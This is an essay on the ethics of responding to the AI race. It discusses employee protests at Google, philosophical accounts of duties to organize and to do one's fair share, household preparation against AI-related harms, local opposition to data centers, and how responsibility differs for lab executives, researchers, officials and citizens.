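Employees have sometimes changed what a rich company does. In 2018 about 4,000 Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The campaigners had chosen a specific contract with an end date, and Google badly needed to keep its AI researchers.

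The letter changed what Google did, but it is much harder to show that it changed what the military could do, because the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025.

In April 2026 hundreds of Google's AI researchers signed another letter, urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse to supply AI for classified military work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google isn't known to have changed course in response. The signers were in a weaker position than their predecessors because several rivals now compete to sell AI to the military. Most employees also can't see how a customer uses a model on a classified network, so they would struggle to notice if Google broke a promise.

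Together, the two letters suggest that employees have the most power over decisions their company can make alone. Many of the protesters in 2018 were satisfied when their company refused to help with drones, even though another company took the work. One company's refusal isn't enough for people who want to slow the AI race, because they need other companies to stop too.

### Is there a duty to organize?

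Someone has to bring a group together, for example by writing the first letter, before the group can be criticized for staying silent. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that people share responsibility for an unjust system if their ordinary, lawful actions help keep it going. Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness because she can't find an affordable apartment near her work, although no landlord or employer has wronged her. Young doesn't blame the many people whose choices produce such a housing market, but she holds that they must join others in changing it. In her view, they have more reason to act if they have power over the system, benefit from it or already belong to a group that could help change it.

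The AI race is similar in that each lab can say it is only responding to competition. On Young's account, a senior researcher with friends at three labs has a much stronger responsibility to organize than someone who pays for a chatbot. But Young gives little guidance on how much anyone must do. In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also questioned Young's reluctance to blame people, arguing that someone who ignores a responsibility for years becomes guilty of ignoring it. This seems right. A researcher who has believed since 2023 that the race is reckless, and has never raised it with a colleague, can hardly say in 2026 that the responsibility concerns only future actions.

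Stephanie Collins gives a more precise account, first in a 2013 article and later in *Group Duties* (2019). Suppose several strangers on a beach see a swimmer drowning, and it takes four people to launch the only boat. Collins argues that the crowd has no duty to rescue the swimmer, because a crowd has no way of making decisions. Each stranger instead has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, for example by shouting for help and responding when others shout. Once the group has formed, it has a duty to launch the boat.

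Anne Schwenkenbecher disagrees about the crowd in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), arguing that people can have a joint duty without belonging to a formal group, when each can see what they could do together. If the strangers all stand still, on her view they have together failed to save the swimmer, while on Collins's view each has failed to get the others moving. Schwenkenbecher's account fits the beach more naturally, because everybody can see the boat. Collins's account fits the labs better, because employees of rival companies often don't know who shares their worries or what they could do about them.

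The organizers of *Pacing the Frontier* did roughly what Collins would ask. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning that people learn that others see a possible need to coordinate, and that those others know it too. But signing a statement doesn't enable the signers to make decisions as a group. To call a walkout or negotiate with the White House, they would first have to choose someone to speak for them.

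The duty to organize must have limits, because a person could try to start countless groups. The duty is hard to avoid when the first step takes little effort, as when a researcher asks five colleagues whether they would sign a conditional pledge. If all five say no and nobody else seems interested, the researcher has probably done enough for now.

### Doing one's part when others won't

A plan can be best for everybody but bad to follow alone. If 40 researchers walk out when 60 are needed, each of the 40 loses 10. The result could be worse than if nobody had left, because the labs would keep working without the people most worried about safety.

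Donald Regan gave a simple version of this problem in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two people each have a button. If both push, the world gains 10 units of value. If neither pushes, it gains 6, and if only one pushes, it gains nothing. The best joint plan is for both to push, but someone who knows that the other won't push shouldn't push either. Regan advises finding out who is willing to cooperate and then doing one's part in the best plan for those people, treating everyone else's behavior as fixed. For the 40 researchers, that might mean refusing to work on one especially dangerous project and publicly explaining why.

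In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose a plan that would be particularly risky if some people failed to do their part. They argue that rapid job losses could unite labor movements across the world behind a ban on frontier AI research. Some people worried about AI would let automation happen quickly or even speed it up, while others organized the angry workers. For simplicity, Sterri and Skjelbred assume that nearly everyone in the AI safety community follows the plan, and they leave partial compliance as a harder question. But if the people speeding up automation do their part and the organizers don't, workers lose their jobs, AI arrives sooner and nobody gets a ban. People should be very reluctant to do harm now in the hope that others will later use it to do good.

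Regan's advice could fail if everyone waits to see who is willing, because then nobody starts. A conditional pledge helps because it lets people show they are willing before they take the risk. Signing a public statement or helping to write a shared safety test is safer still, since it does some good even if few others join. When people don't know whether others will do their part, actions like these are usually better first steps than a walkout.

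People who do their part may also wonder whether they must make up for those who don't. Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that a duty to do good is a shared project, so nobody has to do more because others do less. If ten engineers each owe a day's work on a safety test and five stay home, the other five still owe only a day each. This fits a common sense of fairness, but it seems wrong in emergencies. Suppose two children are drowning in shallow water, and one of the two adults on the shore walks away. Few people think the other adult may save one child and leave. The engineers' situation is somewhere between an ordinary shared task and an emergency. Their absent colleagues have treated them unfairly, but the test will still be unfinished when the lab releases its model, and another day's work is a small sacrifice to finish it.

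## May a person put protecting family and community ahead of influencing the race?

An engineer who spends another day on a shared safety test has one less day for other responses to the dangers of AI, such as helping an elderly parent secure a bank account. Influencing the race changes how likely or how bad a disaster is for everyone, while protecting family and community changes how badly it hits a few people.

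### Lowering the chance and lowering the loss

Economists draw this distinction precisely. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) uses "self-protection" for spending that makes a loss less likely and "self-insurance" for spending that makes it smaller. Replacing old wiring makes a house fire less likely, while installing sprinklers makes it less destructive. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) extends the idea to countries. A country might, for example, try to prevent a war through diplomacy or build shelters in case one comes.

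Most of what families can do about AI is self-insurance in this sense, although people usually call it protection. The right label depends on the event. A mask makes a child less likely to catch a disease, but it is self-insurance against the pandemic, because it reduces one family's loss without making the pandemic less likely. For someone choosing between protecting a family and influencing the AI race, the event that matters is the disaster that everyone shares.

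Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and would do $100,000 of harm to each of the world's roughly two billion households. A parent who spends a month preparing can halve the harm to their own household, which saves it $5,000 on average. If the parent spends the month trying to influence the race instead, and lowers the chance of disaster by one in a billion, the household gains a hundredth of a cent and the world gains $200,000. The two uses of the month do equal good if the parent lowers the chance by one in 40 billion. The parent may not know whether trying to influence the race would raise or lower the chance of disaster, but preparation almost certainly helps somebody.

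Preparing also halves what the household would gain from preventing the disaster, since it now has only $50,000 to lose. That hardly matters for a parent whose influence was worth a hundredth of a cent to the family, but it matters more for people who run labs. Sam Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. An executive who felt safe in such a place would have less personal reason to be careful with everyone else's lives. Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance needn't make people careless if insurers charge careful customers less, but no insurer bases an executive's premium on the danger their lab poses to the world.

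### Which harms a household or a town can guard against

Savings are the usual protection against losing a job, and they work well if another job at similar pay comes along, but often it doesn't. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied Pennsylvania workers in the 1980s and found that long-serving employees who lost jobs at struggling firms earned about 25% less per year over the long term. For someone who earned $60,000, that is $15,000 a year, so savings worth six months' pay would fill the gap for two years. AI could make this worse by taking the next job as well. A union can bargain for severance pay, and a town can avoid depending on one employer, but neither can keep wages up for work that customers no longer pay people to do.

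Households can do much more about fraud. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word, because criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice in a call asking for money. The word is free and works even against a perfect imitation, as long as nobody reveals it. Keeping copies of important files on a disconnected drive limits what a hacker can destroy. But a family can't secure the computers of its bank or hospital, so part of its safety depends on the people who run them.

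Stored supplies help when a cyberattack or an accident cuts off power, water or payments. In March 2025 the European Commission encouraged households to keep at least 72 hours of essentials, which is long enough for engineers to repair many faults. A town with its own well and generators might manage for weeks. If food deliveries stopped for months, even a well-stocked household would depend on the wider economy recovering.

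Against an engineered pandemic, a family can store well-fitting masks and stay at home if others keep delivering food. Whole communities have sometimes done better. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and the territory recorded no influenza deaths, while neighboring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. An island can quarantine itself far more easily than a commuter suburb can. Someone designing a virus might also choose one that spreads before symptoms appear, and a town would then close its roads too late.

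Under political repression, protecting one's family can conflict with influencing the race. If a government used AI to watch everyone, a family would often be safest keeping quiet, but its silence would make it easier for the government to control everyone else. Families with money and foreign passports could leave, but only while another country would take them and was still free. Local newspapers and courts can protect people who stay, but only if some people are willing to risk using them.

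No private measure protects anyone from an AI that kills everybody. A remote shelter might help in a pandemic, but a superintelligence trying to kill people could presumably find it. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong. The economists Cook and Graham studied how people insure and protect things that the market can't perfectly replace. A parent's life insurance gives the children money but doesn't replace the parent, and after extinction no one would be left to receive a payout.

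Private protection therefore helps least in the worst outcomes, mainly because it depends on the rest of the world still functioning. Savings are useful only while shops are open, and stored water is enough only if the utility eventually restores the supply. So even someone who cares only about their own children has a reason to influence the race if they can. A chief executive who lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point protects their children from it better than any shelter would.

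### When a town refuses a data center

The same act can protect a town and slow the race. Residents may oppose a data center because of noise and electricity bills, but frontier labs need data centers to train and run their models. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes these disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life. In two polls that Lichtenberg cites, at least 71% of people opposed a local data center, more than opposed nuclear plants.

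Local opponents of data centers have often won. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that they blocked or delayed between January and March. Opposition groups were active in 49 states, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. The next quarter's count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

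Some local governments now adopt moratoriums on data centers before a developer proposes one in their area. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center in a neighboring city, and that a county in Arkansas adopted one through 2031 although nobody had proposed a specific project there.

Estimates of cancellations vary widely. Heatmap News (2026), in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026*, attributes half of that sum to the third quarter and considers the total an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their cost. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, counts only 16 cancelled projects, worth $64 billion, in the same quarter. For comparison, the largest American technology companies will probably spend more than $800 billion on data centers and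 AI this year, though developers would have spread the cost of the cancelled projects over several years.

All this has slowed construction less than one would expect from the sums. Tom's Hardware reports in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined more than 300 local moratoriums and found that they would probably delay only three projects. Those three account for 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas with moratoriums, not counting a pause in Texas. Developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027, or about 2.3 gigawatts every three weeks. Davis and Olson (2026) also conclude, in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, that the opposition has created isolated bottlenecks but has not stopped the boom.

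The effect could be larger from 2028. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) found that builders had already started on roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states, but not on most of the 62.2 gigawatts due nationwide in 2028. Barkin and colleagues consider a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk to the American buildout.

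Towns can be as replaceable as engineers. If the developer builds in the next county, the town has protected itself but moved the noise elsewhere, and the labs lose only the months it took to find another site. Refusals slow the race when there are so many that good sites run short. Fortune (2026) argues that a thousand local objections, each reasonable by itself, add up to a national constraint. Some of the construction might then move abroad, perhaps to countries that supervise AI less.

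A town may decide for itself how much a data center's water use and noise matter, without having any view about superintelligence. But residents who are mainly concerned about superintelligence should probably say so, because if they campaign only on water, they will have few arguments left once the developer promises to recycle it.

### AI shares as insurance

Marta, a translator who earns $60,000, fears that AI will take her job, so she puts $20,000 into shares of AI companies. If AI replaces translators and the shares triple, she gains $40,000, or eight months' pay. If AI disappoints and the shares halve, she loses $10,000 but keeps her job. The hedge fails in a catastrophe, or if AI takes her job but competition between labs keeps their profits low and passes most of the benefit to customers.

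Marta's share purchase does very little to fund the race. She normally buys from another investor, so the company receives nothing. Her purchase raises the share price very slightly, which makes it a little easier for the company to raise money and pay its staff in shares. Even if all $20,000 reached the companies, it would cover less than one second of this year's $800 billion in spending. A pension fund that buys $2 billion of newly issued shares gives the company enough to cover about 22 hours at the same rate.

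Like a lab employee's equity, the shares also give Marta a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. The temptation is small for a voter with $20,000 at stake, but an official who writes rules for the labs shouldn't own such shares. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) that a charity may have good reason to invest in companies it opposes, because it then has the most money when they are doing the most harm. Marta could apply this idea by promising part of any gain to other translators who lose their work.

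### How much does a person owe?

Peter Singer gave a very demanding answer in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He argued that people must prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer held that neither the child's distance nor the presence of other people who could help makes a moral difference. Taken strictly, the principle requires people to keep giving until giving more would hurt them as much as it helped others.

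Singer's view leaves little room for favoring one's family, but it doesn't require everyone to work on AI, because it applies only to what a person can prevent. A citizen with no foreseeable effect on the race may do far more good by paying for malaria nets. If so, Singer's view counts equally against spending a month on campaigning and against stockpiling food.

Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people have a personal prerogative, a permission to give their own lives and projects more weight than an impartial view would. Roughly, a person may decline to do what is best overall if what they would lose by doing it, multiplied by some number, is at least as large as what others would lose if they declined. The earlier example shows how large that number must be before a parent may spend the month preparing one household.

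| How much the month would lower the chance of disaster | Value to the world | Weight needed to put the household first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | $200 | Less than 1 |
| 1 in a billion | $200,000 | 40 |
| 1 in a million | $200 million | 40,000 |
| 1 in a thousand | $200 billion | 40 million |

Scheffler didn't specify how much extra weight his prerogative allows. Many parents' spending suggests that they give their own children at least 40 times the weight they give a stranger's. Hardly anyone would defend a weight of 40 million. The prerogative can therefore excuse an ordinary parent for putting family first but not the head of a lab, whose choices could affect far more strangers, even if they love their children equally.

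Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that a permission based only on what a person stands to lose allows too much. If people may let a stranger die rather than lose $10,000, the same reasoning seems to let them kill a stranger to gain $10,000. Defenders can answer by limiting the permission to failing to help. Under that limit, an engineer may skip a safety campaign to be with their children, but can't justify speeding up a dangerous race on the grounds that the salary pays for the children's school.

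In later work Scheffler argued that relationships create duties as well as permissions. To value a friendship for its own sake is partly to see the friend's needs as giving you duties that a stranger's needs don't. A parent who leaves a sick child alone to attend a policy meeting has failed in a duty to the child, even if the meeting does some good. Scheffler also took seriously the objection that such duties benefit people who already have the most, since rich families can protect one another better than poor ones can. A town can reduce this inequality by putting its emergency generator in the school, where everyone can use it.

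Liam Murphy limits what a person owes to their share of what everyone together would have to do. If making AI safe cost $100 billion a year and everyone paid the same share of their income, each person would owe a thousandth of it, since world income is roughly $100 trillion. Someone who earns $60,000 would owe $60, or about two hours' work. If hardly anybody else paid, Singer would ask for more because the danger would remain. Murphy would let them stop at $60, but he wouldn't excuse someone who did nothing.

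Murphy's limit also applies only to the duty to help. A factory owner can't justify poisoning a river by pointing out that other factories do the same. People who create the danger from AI need some other defense, such as that their work makes the outcome better.

### An executive, a researcher, an official and a citizen

In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) borrow from climate ethics five grounds for dividing responsibility and apply them to AI: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. Desert usually concerns what people have already done, but they extend it to people who are now creating risks or possible benefits. Ability includes knowledge, money and control. Desert and ability both give companies, governments and people who work with AI more responsibility than most individuals. Persson and Hedlund also warn that responsibility brings influence, so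 leaving AI to those most able to guide it would make powerful people even more powerful.

A person can have duties because of their power (ability) or their contribution (desert). People also acquire duties by taking on a role, as lifeguards do.

| | Power | Contribution | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab executive | Can delay or cancel a model | Directs the work that creates the danger | Answers to investors and customers |
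| Researcher | Can report a fault or refuse a task | Does part of the work | Must report results honestly |
| Official | Can write or enforce rules | Little, unless the official promotes the race | Must serve the whole public |
| Citizen | Has a vote and a say in local decisions | At most a subscription or a few shares | May be a parent, carer or neighbor |

The executive has the least room to put family first. An executive may store food and go home for dinner, but no plausible prerogative excuses failing to use the power to delay a dangerous model. Much of what the executive owes is a duty to stop endangering people. If Scheffler's prerogative and Murphy's fair share apply only to duties to help, neither reduces that duty. Investors also have claims on the executive, but they can't give permission to risk other people's lives.

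A researcher's obligations depend mostly on the work they do. Someone who trains frontier models has to justify doing so before asking whether they owe extra help. A safety researcher whose child falls ill may leave the job without wronging anyone. But if the researcher stays and approves test results without reading them, the child's illness is a poor excuse, because colleagues and the public rely on those results.

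Officials have the least freedom to favor their own family and community. Suppose a health official learns in a confidential briefing that a dangerous virus has escaped from a laboratory. It would be wrong, though natural, for the official to phone a sister and tell her to leave the city before the public hears, because the official received the information on everyone's behalf. In an ordinary week, the same official may buy masks for the family, as anybody else may.

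A citizen with no special access has the strongest claim to put family and community first. Their vote is one of millions, but perhaps nobody else will help their grandfather secure his bank account, so they may be much harder to replace at home than in politics. Persson and Hedlund add that people's abilities can change. If there are good reasons for vulnerable people to have more say over AI, those people may have a duty to learn more about it, and others may have a duty to help them. For instance, a hospital porter might ask the hospital for training before it brings in a system that assigns shifts.

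### Free riding and defeatism

Critics may call private preparation, such as storing water, free riding, which means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing a fair share. The charge fits someone who hopes that others will slow the race and does nothing to help them, whether or not that person stores water. Storing water takes nothing from the people who campaign, and in an emergency it leaves more of the public supply for households that have stored none.

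Some precautions do push the harm onto others. A visible steering lock may send a thief to the next car. Lojack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, discouraged theft in general because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt estimated in 1998 that the owners who paid for it received only about a tenth of the benefit. A well-secured home computer also protects strangers, since criminals can't use it to attack them. Whether buying masks hurts others depends on timing. Someone who buys them in a quiet year gives manufacturers a reason to make more, but in early 2020 American officials asked the public to stop buying masks that hospitals needed.

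Critics call preparing for a disaster defeatist because they think people who prepare have accepted it, and that if enough people do so, nobody will try to prevent it. This criticism is fair to an executive who could change the outcome but builds a shelter instead, and much less fair to a parent who owns a fire extinguisher and also votes to fund the fire department. Preparation can also make it easier to influence the race. An employee with a year's savings can afford to resign, and neighbors who have met to plan for power cuts will find it easier to meet about a data center.

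Defenders of preparation can also reply that, for most people, protecting a few others is the only response to AI that they can be sure of carrying out. It doesn't require a lab, a rival or a government to agree, and it seldom does harm. It isn't guaranteed to work, since a secret word may save a grandmother's money but won't stop a virus. The most useful steps are also quick. A family can agree on a word, copy its files and store three days' water in a weekend, which leaves time for the two hours in Murphy's calculation. Storing a second year of food takes far more time and money and protects against far fewer plausible disasters, so the family could probably do more good by helping a neighbor prepare.
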